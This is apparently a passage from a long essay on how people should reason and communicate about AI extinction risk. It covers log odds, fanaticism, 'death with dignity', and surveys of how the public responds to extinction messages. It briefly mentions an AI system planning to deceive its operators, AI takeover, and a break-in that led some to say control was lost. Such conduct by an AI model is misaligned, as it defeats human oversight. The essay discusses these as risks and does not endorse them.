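Yudkowsky proposes to measure progress by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If P is the chance of survival, the odds are P / (1 − P), so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 1% chance means odds of 1/99. The base-2 logarithm of the odds gives the log odds in bits, and adding one bit doubles the odds.

| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
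|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

This scale is based on what Yudkowsky calls the logistic success curve, an S-shaped graph of the chance of success against effort, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A project near the bottom can double its chances and still seem to have gone from 0% to 0%. In log odds, the curve becomes a straight line, so equal progress adds the same number of bits anywhere along it.

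Log odds can also help people who disagree about the danger agree on how much a piece of work would help. If one researcher puts the chance of survival at 80% and another at 1%, they may still both judge that a new safety technique would double the odds. That would raise the first researcher's estimate from 80% to 89% and the second's from 1% to 2%.

But the expected benefit of a bit depends on the starting probability. One bit adds about 17 times as many percentage points at 50% as it does at 1%, and lives saved depend on the percentage points. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that survival stands at 50% and a 90% chance that it stands at 1%. A project that adds one bit in either case raises the overall chance of survival by about 2.5 points, and nearly two-thirds of that gain comes from the hopeful case. A project that adds two bits in the hopeful case and nothing in the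 grim one raises it by 3 points. The second project is the better choice, even though it adds only 0.2 bits on average, compared with one bit for the first. The wager is therefore right that unlikely but hopeful worlds can deserve more attention than their probability suggests.

Anyone who tried to maximise average log odds of survival would also be too cautious. They would choose a guaranteed 10% chance of survival over a coin toss between a 1% chance and a 25% chance, even though the coin toss gives humanity a 13% chance overall.

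Log odds are easier to defend as a guide to the early stages of a long effort. A gambler who stakes everything on a 51% chance of doubling it makes a favourable bet, but after ten such bets in a row, the chance of having any money left is about 0.12%. People who expect many more opportunities to improve the odds have a similar reason to avoid gambles that could eliminate those opportunities. Small gains can also build on each other. Starting from 1%, seven bits bring the chance of survival to 56%. The first bit adds one percentage point and the seventh adds 17, but the seventh would add little without the other six. The first bit is worth only its one point if nobody is likely to add the rest.

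### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

A large enough V makes the wager almost impossible to refuse. Suppose someone sets V at 10¹⁵ because the future could contain an enormous number of people. Prevention is then worth 20 even if the chance that the world is recoverable is one in a trillion, so no evidence anyone is likely to gather could show that it was time to stop.

Philosophers call the willingness to make such trades fanaticism. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, defines it as the view that for any guaranteed benefit and any probability, however tiny, that probability of some sufficiently larger benefit is better. He rejects this view and reports that his conviction grows stronger with reflection.

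Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is hard to reject. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

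Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive features. Reckless theories imply that a person should give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vastly better. Timid theories sometimes allow a person to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The rest imply that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

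One way to avoid recklessness is to cap how valuable an outcome can be, so that extra years eventually add almost nothing. Another is to round very small probabilities down to zero. Both have drawbacks. Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism partly because, according to a summary of his paper, anyone who rejects it must sometimes let a minuscule difference in probability outweigh an astronomical difference in value.

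The dispute over fanaticism is still open. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Cambridge University Press, 2026), Tarsney examines the arguments for and against fanaticism in moral decisions. A summary of another of his papers describes a middle position, permissivism, on which people can have incomplete preferences about long-shot, high-stakes gambles and so be neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism.

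People who give recovery a one-in-ten chance do not need to take a side in this dispute. If d is 0.02, the combined effort of everyone working on prevention has a 0.2% chance of making the difference, and people buy insurance against smaller risks than that. One researcher among 10,000 might have only a one-in-five-million chance of making the difference, but a single vote in a large election also rarely decides the result. The philosophical problem becomes serious for people who think recovery is almost impossible and justify their work only by the size of the future, because their case for prevention depends on a theory that many philosophers reject.

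### Weighing worlds instead of picking one

The wager withstands these objections only if people weigh the possible worlds without assuming that they live in a convenient one. For each world, they multiply its probability by the difference their work would make there and by what that difference is worth. They then add up the results, including any harm.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, does part of this calculation for different dates at which AI might fully automate AI research. The value of reducing the risk of an AI takeover depends on how much the risk falls and how good the future would be without a takeover, and both vary with the date. Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30–50% more if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027. Cutting the risk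 by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore be worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. A wager that uses a single V for every recoverable world leaves out this difference in value.

For people who think control is probably lost but aren't sure, this version usually supports continuing with prevention. It favours work that would help in many of the scenarios where recovery is possible, such as training researchers or building ways to detect dangerous behaviour. It doesn't justify reckless schemes, and it isn't a reason to believe, or to tell others, that recovery is likely.

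The better choice between prevention and adaptation can change with p. If d × V is 2 and adaptation is worth 0.5 in lost worlds, the two are equally valuable when p is 0.2. When p is 0.3, prevention is worth 0.6 and adaptation 0.35. When p is 0.1, prevention is worth 0.2 and adaptation 0.45. A declaration of loss that persuaded a careful listener to lower p from 0.3 to 0.1 would therefore give them a reason to switch to adaptation, and they would be right to switch if the evidence behind it was good. But a listener who takes the declaration literally is certain that control is gone and sets p to zero. The AI wager can't persuade them, just as Pascal's wager can't persuade an atheist who is certain that God does not exist.

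## Believing the worst while working for the best

The wager argument gives people who expect catastrophe a reason to keep trying to prevent it, but they may find the reason hard to act on. A researcher who expects her project to fail may do it badly, persuade herself that it will succeed, or quit. Philosophers have studied this problem in climbers, lawyers and people giving up smoking. In April 2022, people working on AI safety argued about how it applied to them.

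### The climber's leap

In *Is Life Worth Living?*, the American philosopher William James imagines a climber who can escape a mountainside only by making a terrible leap. She jumps well if she trusts herself, but if she doubts herself, she hesitates until she is trembling, then jumps in despair and falls. James concludes that believing in success is wise as well as brave here, because the belief helps her succeed.

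This is a beneficial case of Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose the climber has an 80% chance of landing safely if she expects to succeed and a 30% chance if she expects to fall. Whichever estimate she believes will be accurate, so she may as well believe the more useful one. But James's argument doesn't support every hopeful belief, since a climber who feels certain of landing safely will still be wrong about one leap in five.

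James accepted that wishing can't change the movements of the stars or the facts of history. If the point of no return has already passed, it is one of those facts, and confidence won't undo it. If it hasn't passed, a researcher's confidence may improve her own experiments a good deal, but it will hardly affect whether humanity keeps control of AI. James's answer was that a feather can tip a large mass that is only just balanced. That should encourage people who think the outcome is close, but it offers much less to someone who puts the chance of survival at 1%.

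The climber also has no other way off the mountain. If she could wait for a rope, her confidence might kill her. AI developers could still wait, so those who feel sure they can control a superhuman system may be making that mistake.

James also admired people who fought on against terrible odds, such as the Waldenses, a persecuted Christian community in the Alps. In 1686 they fought the armies of France and Piedmont until only 80 of their fighting men were still alive and free. Three years later, between 800 and 900 of the exiles marched home, and within six months only 400 were left. They survived because the Duke of Savoy broke off his alliance with Louis XIV and let them stay. The story is weak evidence that persistence works, because communities that fought on and were wiped out seldom become inspiring examples. But it fits Yudkowsky's view that survival would depend on a lucky break.

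### Planning on a premise you don't believe

James tells the climber to believe she will succeed, but people can't usually believe something just because believing it would help. Many philosophers think belief responds to evidence more or less automatically. Acceptance is easier to choose. In an example from Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, a lawyer thinks her client is guilty but accepts his innocence while she defends him. She builds her case on that premise without changing her private opinion.

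In 1989, the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined acceptance as a policy of using a claim as a premise. He held that acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing, whereas belief is involuntary and comes in degrees. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one setting and not in another, and distinguishes this from pretence. When designing an experiment, a safety researcher might accept that there will be time to use the results, but she needn't accept this when deciding whether to save for a pension.

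Acceptance is all-or-nothing, which is useful because a team either runs an experiment or doesn't. But once a team has built a plan on a premise, it can easily forget how unlikely the premise was. This is how teams pile up the convenient assumptions that Yudkowsky complains about.

Soter thinks acceptance takes work, because people have to notice each time the belief they have set aside starts to guide their thinking, stop it, and reason from the accepted premise instead. This is fairly easy over a short period. If a friend is usually late for lunch, you can accept that he will be on time, so you arrive promptly and make no other plans. It is much harder for a parent who believes his child has lied about something serious but decides to take the child's word in general, because the belief could surface in almost any conversation. Soter expects people to slip when they are distracted or have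 too much else to think about, though they might improve with practice.

A researcher whose job, friends and reading all concern AI is more like the parent than the person waiting for lunch. On Soter's account, the researcher could plan for a recoverable world, but doing so for years would wear her out. This prediction is tentative, because Soter bases the account on psychological research into how people control their emotions, and nobody has tested it on people who expect the end of the world.

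Many pessimists can avoid some of this strain. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that control is recoverable already believes her work might help. She needs acceptance only if she can't work without assuming that it will help.

### Resolving to do something difficult

Promises raise a similar problem. Suppose you resolve to quit smoking, knowing that most people who resolve to quit fail. According to Marušić's *Evidence and Agency*, you seem irrational if you believe you will succeed and insincere if you don't. Some people conclude that you can responsibly promise only to try, but Marušić rejects that answer in a 3:AM interview, *Evidence agency and bad faith*.

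Marušić's own solution, in *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), depends on whether the action is up to you. If it is, your reasons for doing it help determine what you can rationally believe you will do, so you can sometimes rationally believe you will succeed even when the evidence suggests otherwise. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler discuss someone who is thinking of running a marathon that assigns its starting places by lottery. She can only estimate her chance of getting a place, but she has to decide whether to train, and she would be dodging that decision if she merely predicted what she was likely to do.

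No single person decides whether humanity keeps control of AI, so Marušić's argument doesn't entitle anyone to believe that humanity will. But the argument does cover smaller commitments, which a pessimist can make wholeheartedly. A researcher can sincerely promise to spend five years on safety, even if she knows many of her colleagues have burned out, and a company's directors can promise not to release a model that fails its safety tests.

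She may still lose heart after a series of failures. Morton and Paul, in *Grit*, argue that people often quit because they stop expecting further effort to succeed, not only because they lack willpower. An earlier draft of the paper (Paul and Morton 2016) gives the example of a scholar who takes yet another journal rejection as proof that she lacks ability. People with grit need stronger evidence than an impartial observer would before they lower their expectations, a trait Morton and Paul call epistemic resilience. Morton and Paul think this can be rational up to a point, because the same evidence often permits more than one reasonable conclusion. How far it is rational depends partly on whether the person faces severe poverty or oppression.

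Suppose three failed experiments would persuade an outsider that a safety technique is hopeless, while the researcher who invented it waits for six. Her patience is reasonable if the first three failures had several plausible explanations, but she is wasting her time if they revealed a basic flaw. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises the further problem of how to reconcile her reasoning before she commits with her reasoning afterwards. She might judge the technique too unpromising to start, but promising enough to continue if she had already started.

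Epistemic resilience protects hope that is still reasonable, but it can't help people who have already concluded that they will almost certainly fail. If Morton and Paul are right about why people quit, anyone who spreads that conclusion should expect some listeners to stop working, even if he urges them to carry on.

### "Death with dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that MIRI had a new strategy called "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to learn how to align AI with human intentions and that survival was unattainable. He still wanted people to keep working.

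Yudkowsky talked about dignity for a psychological reason. He wanted to give people a goal they could reach, so he counted each improvement in humanity's log odds of survival as a gain in dignity. He imagined researchers who discover that an AI system may be planning to deceive its operators. Their managers proceed anyway, and everyone dies. He thought this would still be more dignified than if nobody had looked.

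*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short commentary on LessWrong, describes three ways to avoid giving up when success looks very unlikely. People can change their psychology, which is hard. They can change their beliefs and hope for the best, but a false belief about AI will distort their other judgements. Or they can change their goal, as Yudkowsky proposed, like soldiers in a hopeless battle who resolve to fight to the last breath. Acceptance is a fourth way, which keeps the grim belief and the original goal and changes only the premise that people plan from.

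Much of Yudkowsky's post consists of questions from imaginary readers, one of whom asks whether dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. He replies that it can't, since giving up wouldn't improve the odds. But he admits that he is now trying a little less hard himself. He had worked hardest when he put the chance of survival at around 50%, where effort made the most difference, and he eased off as his estimate fell, partly because he was somewhat burned out.

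Another reader asks whether it would be better to lie to keep people calm and donating. Yudkowsky objects that if good people lie, nobody can rely on what they say, and they can no longer coordinate. If an unexpected chance of survival appeared, they would first have to undo their own deceptions. He also rejects self-deception, because he expects only people who have kept facing reality to be able to use such a chance.

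He conceded that frank talk might drive some people to do foolish things. He wrote that he had tried for years to avoid causing panic, and it hadn't particularly worked. He would not abandon his own ethics for desperate schemes that he expected to fail anyway.

### Was it a joke?

The last imaginary reader points out the date and asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, and calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate. When the reader asks which version to believe, he says to work out what is true. He had introduced this exchange as an easy line of retreat for people who might panic. That fits poorly with his refusal to tell reassuring lies, since he was offering nervous readers a comforting falsehood, even if he made it easy to see through.

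Many readers were confused, and a colleague at MIRI posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, endorsed. The colleague wrote that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, though readers shouldn't take phrases like "0%" literally. By this account, Yudkowsky's belief was slightly weaker than the post's wording. He thought survival was extremely unlikely, but not impossible.

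The colleague also denied that MIRI had given up or that its staff all shared Yudkowsky's outlook. In a survey the year before, five MIRI researchers had put the risk of a disastrous outcome from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so three of them saw at least a 30% chance of avoiding one. The sample is tiny, and other staff may have been gloomier or more hopeful. But a reader who took the announcement as the whole organisation's position would have been misled.

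One reader told the colleague that some people working on other approaches felt "hung out to dry". They had heard that nearly everything they were trying would fail, and nobody had told them what to do instead. The colleague suggested looking for new approaches to alignment, finding ways to understand what happens inside AI models, and building skilled teams that could act quickly if the outlook improved. The advice was useful, but it was in a comment thread that most readers of the announcement probably never saw.

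### "Play to your outs"

Days later, Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, replied with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He objected to the gloomy name rather than the strategy. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their lives. A card player who plays to her outs knows she will probably lose, but she stays alert and busy looking for a way to win. Ladish saw no conflict between hope and long odds, and said thinking about a wonderful future helped him get up in the morning.

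Both posts drew comments about motivation. Yudkowsky's received more than 540 comments of all kinds. One reader said that helping humanity die with dignity was "tantamount to giving up", and doubted they would work nearly as hard for it. Another said the post had helped convince them that nobody knew how to solve the problem, so they would try to solve it themselves. Asked about their plans, they said they would probably spend four days that month thinking about alignment and that it would probably remain a hobby. A third said the post had led them to change the direction of their life somewhat radically.

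More worryingly, Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had told him Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure had hurt their motivation. Ladish was fairly sure the effect was real but didn't know how large it was. If pessimism discourages the few people with the most relevant skills, a larger number of enthusiastic beginners might not make up for the loss. But this is one person's experience, told second-hand by someone arguing against the gloomy framing.

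Other readers worried about Ladish's version. Some repeated the objection that nobody knows all of humanity's outs, and one feared that his slogan would encourage rash plans. This reader argued that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so even a few reckless people could outweigh many sensible ones. Ladish agreed the concern was legitimate but replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That example isn't very reassuring, since the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, though perhaps incompetent, killed more than a dozen people.

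Some readers preferred Yudkowsky's framing because it would prepare people emotionally. If survival depends on a lucky break at the last moment, the people who could use it shouldn't be facing the danger for the first time. One commenter had needed a period of mourning and acceptance in 2017, but didn't think it was the right mood for getting through a day's work. It seems sensible to face the odds when choosing a career or a project, then stop dwelling on them until there is new evidence or another choice to make.

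All of this testimony comes from a small community of people who already cared about AI risk and chose to comment. Nobody counted how many researchers left or joined the field because of either post, and those who quietly lost interest were the least likely to say so. The comments do show that the same message can discourage one person and motivate another. The argument was still going in April 2025, when another LessWrong post linked to Ladish's essay and collected different approaches to confronting doom.

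### What to tell the people who follow you

The problem is harder for leaders, because other people rely on what they say. Suppose the director of a safety laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that the world is still recoverable. She plans as though it is, and has to decide what to tell her staff and funders.

The director could describe only the plan. Everything she said might be true, and her staff might work better without hearing the odds. But they would probably assume that she expected the plan to succeed. A lawyer who speaks as though her guilty client is innocent deceives nobody, because everyone in the courtroom knows that this is her job. The director's staff have no such reason to discount her confidence, and they may be turning down other careers because of it.

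When a director doesn't state her odds, funders can also put money into the wrong work. Using the figures from the end of the previous section, a funder who guessed from the director's manner that she put the chance of a recoverable world at 30% would pay for prevention. If the funder knew her estimate was 10% and trusted her judgement, adaptation would be the better choice.

Alternatively, the director could state only the probability. That would be honest, but many listeners would hear "10%" as "no", and even those who understood it wouldn't know what to do next. Some of Yudkowsky's readers complained about this. A single figure can also sound more authoritative than it is. In the MIRI survey, the implied chances of avoiding disaster ranged from 2% to 34% among five people at the same organisation.

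The best answer is to state both the forecast and the plan, and to keep them separate. The director could tell her staff that control has probably been lost, that she sees about one chance in ten that it hasn't, and that the laboratory's work would help in that case. She could explain what the plan assumes, what evidence would make her abandon it, and why some of her colleagues disagree about the odds. Staff could then decide whether a one-in-ten chance is enough for them. Yudkowsky's post is a poor test of this approach, because he mixed his forecast with jokes and said little about what people should work on.

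Some people will still lose heart when they hear the odds, and the director may lose staff she badly needs. But she can still change her message later. If the odds improve, people will have some reason to believe her when she says so. If she concludes that prevention is hopeless and asks them to prepare for the aftermath, they will already know that she had long doubted the plan.

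## Experiments on people: what messages about AI extinction do to support and action

The readers who commented on Yudkowsky's and Ladish's posts already cared about AI risk. Campaigners who want new laws or a treaty also need to know how everyone else reacts to being told that AI could kill them. Since 2023, researchers have run several tests of messages about AI risk, often comparing warnings of extinction with warnings about more immediate dangers, such as lost jobs or harm to children. The extinction messages tend to rank last. This doesn't by itself show that talk of doom makes people give up, because people can ignore a warning for other reasons, and even the lowest-ranked message can persuade some of them.

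### Ranking messages against each other

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which includes human extinction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling.

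Messages about jobs did best, and those about children did very well. Messages about existential risk came last overall. They were last or second to last in most demographic groups, but reached fourth among people aged 18 to 24. A message's theme mattered more than its style.

Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. People who rate messages one at a time often give nearly all of them high marks, and MaxDiff prevents this by forcing them to choose. The participants answered almost 16,000 questions in total, and each message appeared about 3,500 times, so existential risk is unlikely to have come last by chance.

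The wording may have contributed to this result, however. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower its score a lot. In the mental health theme, a line about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real was very unpopular. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, because people chose its other two messages as best about as often as they chose them as worst.

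### Why a message can come last and still work

A simple way to score a message in MaxDiff is to count how often people choose it as the best, subtract how often they choose it as the worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. Each question produces one best and one worst, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores average zero. Some messages must therefore score zero or less, even if every message persuades people.

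A MaxDiff ranking doesn't include a control group that reads no message, so researchers can't tell from it whether a message makes people more or less likely to act. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition without reading anything, and four messages would raise that to 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%. The fourth message would rank last, although it more than doubles the number of signatures. The ranking could be the same if all four messages put people off and cut the share to 8%, 7%, 6% and 5%.

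Trippenbach and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that messages about existential risk are ineffective. They found that Americans thought the other themes were more compelling. That helps a campaign that can use only one message, but it doesn't show that mentioning extinction achieves nothing, let alone that it backfires.

The participants were also guessing about their own behaviour. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore lead more people to retrain than to sign petitions.

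Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people respond badly to extinction warnings because they avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. If they are right, most people who hear about extinction push the thought away or never take it seriously. This is different from fatalism, because someone who thinks an AI catastrophe only happens in films doesn't expect one.

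### From reading to acting

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, set out to measure action more directly. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors back projects, the Lab noted that most people tell pollsters they are concerned about AI, but few join campaigns. It planned to tell different groups about different harms, then measure both what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

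The Lab's March 2026 trial covered eleven harms and 3,467 British adults. The researchers registered the trial in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures each harm's effect relative to the largest one. If so, reading about extinction had about a seventh of the effect of reading about environmental damage, but the index doesn't show how large either effect was. Environmental damage might have raised people's willingness to act by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale and extinction by 0.07, or the figures might have been 0.1 and 0.014. Campaigners would gain far more by switching from extinction to environmental damage in the first case than in the second.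 If the Lab divided people equally, only about 300 read about each harm, so harms with similar scores could easily change order if the trial were repeated.

By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is better evidence than a stated intention, since people often don't do what they say they will. But the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it can't show which harm persuaded them. The participants had also just spent time reading about the dangers of AI, unlike most people who sign petitions in ordinary life.

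Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act if they thought the harm was happening now or felt concern for others. Fear and fatalism did not predict action. If fatalism strongly discouraged people, the more fatalistic participants should have been noticeably less willing to act, so this result is weak evidence against the idea that fatalism stops the public from acting. It is weak because the trial compared topics and didn't make a random group of participants fatalistic. The Lab would also have had trouble detecting an effect if few participants felt fatalistic to begin with. The finding about anger has a similar weakness, since people who get angry about AI may have been readier to sign a petition anyway.

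Jobs came first in the American ranking but well behind environmental harms in the British trial, partly because Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include environmental harms as a theme. The countries and tasks also differed. Participants in one study chose the most compelling message, while those in the other decided what to do after reading about a harm. Extinction came last in both studies, so it is fairly likely to be a poor topic for a campaign aimed at the general public, at least in the way these researchers described it.

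Attitudes can also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes preregistered experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with an AI system raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The effects on behaviour did not correlate with the effects on attitudes. These experiments tested AI as a persuader and did not involve warnings of extinction, but they are a reason for caution about any study that measures only concern and assumes that action will follow.

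### Does extinction crowd out other worries?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about harms that AI is already doing, such as biased hiring decisions. Their experiments, published in PNAS in 2025, tested some critics' view that extinction warnings distract the public from these present harms. Among the 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some read the catastrophe headlines and others read about AI's present harms or its benefits.

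Hoes and Gilardi compared people who had read different things, so they could show that extinction messages have an effect, which a ranking can't show. People don't simply shut out the idea of extinction, despite the claim that they avoid reminders of death. But participants still worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe, and the experiments measured concern, which may not lead to action.

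The experiments also tested a few headlines rather than a years-long campaign. People can worry about extinction and biased hiring at once, but parliaments have limited time for debate and charities have limited budgets, so extinction could still crowd out other problems in politics.

### Making catastrophe believable

People may respond more to the risk of extinction if they can see how it could happen. In the Social Change Lab trial, reading about AI-enabled warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did. An earlier message test, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, used short stories that its researchers drafted with ChatGPT in June 2023. All the stories increased concern about AI, and those with an identifiable victim increased it more.

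A real incident may do even better. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a script as they listen. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

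For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable persuasive effect, and that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering. Several mentioned films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

The participants also supported six specific policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. In the first round, they supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these policies to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men feared that China would carry on if the United States restrained itself, and most of them favoured a binding international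 agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

Hirschman would have called the liberals' complaint a version of the futility thesis. But people who expect a rule to fail because nobody enforces it may still want better enforcement, so their doubts don't make them fatalists. They may need to hear how inspectors would catch a company that cheats, which is a different argument from the one about AI's dangers.

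Focus groups can show why people believe something and which words they use, but not how common a view is. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and a few talkative participants can sway a group. The comparison between the two rounds is also unreliable, because nobody randomly assigned people to hear about the executives or the break-in, and several other things changed at the same time. For example, the second script included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that it is dehumanising. The break-in could have made most of the difference, but only a randomised trial could establish that.

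An older case supports this. Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that raised public interest in an issue. They argue that nuclear war was easier to imagine than an AI takeover because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of their own cities. This explanation is plausible, though it also suits their theory. If it's right, people can respond to the threat of mass death when they can connect it to something real, and AI incidents could make extinction messages more effective than they were in 2025.

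Engagious followed its account of the break-in with a list of policies, so participants heard both that the danger was real and that the government could act on it. But people who hear only about the danger might conclude, as De Grasse did after the same break-in, that humans have lost control of AI.

### Persuading officials and mobilising the public

Extinction messages have a better record with politicians. With three full-time staff, the campaign group ControlAI used such messages to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Few groups that campaign on jobs or children could expect that much support with so few staff.

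Part of the difference is that a campaign aimed at legislators has to reach fewer people. If one person in ten responds to a message, a campaign that needs a million supporters has to reach ten million people, but one that needs a hundred legislators has to reach only a thousand. Campaigners can also talk to a legislator for long enough to explain how a catastrophe might happen and answer objections. And because legislators have more power to act, they have less reason than ordinary voters to think the problem is out of their hands.

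However, ControlAI's record is not an experiment. Politicians who agree to meet campaigners may be more sympathetic than those who don't, and nobody knows how many would have given their support after hearing about a different danger. Supporting a campaign is also much easier for a politician than voting for a law that powerful companies oppose. Britain's planned AI bill stalled despite this support.

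Trippenbach and colleagues think officials won't stand up to the AI industry without pressure from voters. They argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, institutions and well-connected people largely decide the outcome, and that AI companies have plenty of money for lobbying. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argues against building a popular movement. He expects such attempts to make the debate over AI policy worse, and warns that safety advocates won't be able to control what they start.

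The movement against extinction from AI is small but growing. About 300 people came to a London protest by the campaign group PauseAI in February 2026, its largest until then. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November. A petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project was cancelled. Signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a march, so the gap in support is smaller than the gap in numbers. But the people in Pennsylvania also had a definite target and a good chance of winning, which a march for a worldwide pause can't offer.

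Warnings of catastrophe easily attract attention. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril". His message received about a million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours, according to Fortune (2026). That is about one repost for every 200 views, and reposting commits a person to very little.

Campaigners could try to win public support by talking about AI's effects on jobs and children, and let the resulting laws protect against extinction as well. Trippenbach and colleagues favour this approach and point out that safety testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers would help with both kinds of danger. They admit that politicians might stop at something superficial, such as an age limit for chatbots.

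The approach works less well for people who want drastic measures. A parent worried about chatbots has a good reason to support safety tests, but not the worldwide halt that Krueger wants. Campaigners who want a halt will eventually have to explain why ordinary regulation isn't enough, and for many of them the reason is the risk of extinction. If they talk only about jobs, their supporters will misunderstand what the campaign is for.

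A campaign can use different messages for different people, provided they are all true. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* identifies at least six ways of thinking about AI in Britain, based on a survey of 2,911 British adults and five focus groups. An average score for extinction could hide a minority who care about it a lot, and a small movement might need only that minority.

### "Too late" and "still preventable"

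The four main studies compare different dangers, or different ways of making a danger believable. None compares people who hear that a catastrophe can still be prevented with people who hear that it is too late, so the studies can't show whether declaring control lost makes people give up or is harmless. An extinction message may come with a plan for survival, as MIRI's does, or with the claim that no plan will work. Its low score in a ranking of topics doesn't show which version would do more damage.

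FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closer to the question. It advises people who write about AI to move away from stories about "inevitable harms" and explain how developers could design the technology to serve the public. The institute tested its suggestions in survey experiments, focus groups and interviews. The advice fits the theory that people need to see something they can do. But it is part of a strategy that also includes new explanations, metaphors, issues and values, so even if the whole strategy succeeded, we wouldn't know how much the word "inevitable" matters. The report also focuses more on problems such as bias than on extinction.

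A direct test would give three groups the same description of the danger. One group would then read that governments can still prevent the catastrophe, another would read that it is too late, and the third would read no ending. A fourth group would read something unrelated. Researchers would then invite everyone to sign two real petitions, one for stricter AI laws and one for emergency supplies and backup power. Only people who lost interest in both would look like fatalists, because those who had turned to adaptation would still be interested in the second.

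The researchers would also have to ask whether people believed what they had read. If most of the "too late" group thought the writer was exaggerating, the experiment would show the effect of reading that control is lost, but not of believing it. The two effects could even be opposite, because such a message may alarm people who only half believe it.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose 25% of people sign the first petition after reading that the catastrophe is preventable, and 20% after reading that it's too late. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group. With four groups, that comes to 4,400 people, about 900 more than took part in the Social Change Lab trial.

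Even then, the results would apply mainly to members of the public who had read a few paragraphs about AI. The damage that theory predicts depends more on researchers, donors, officials and AI developers, who have heard the arguments many times and pay attention to what their colleagues and rivals believe. Climate researchers have had much longer to study how people respond to messages of hope and doom, though they face some of the same difficulties.

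## Experiments on people: hope, doom and action on climate change

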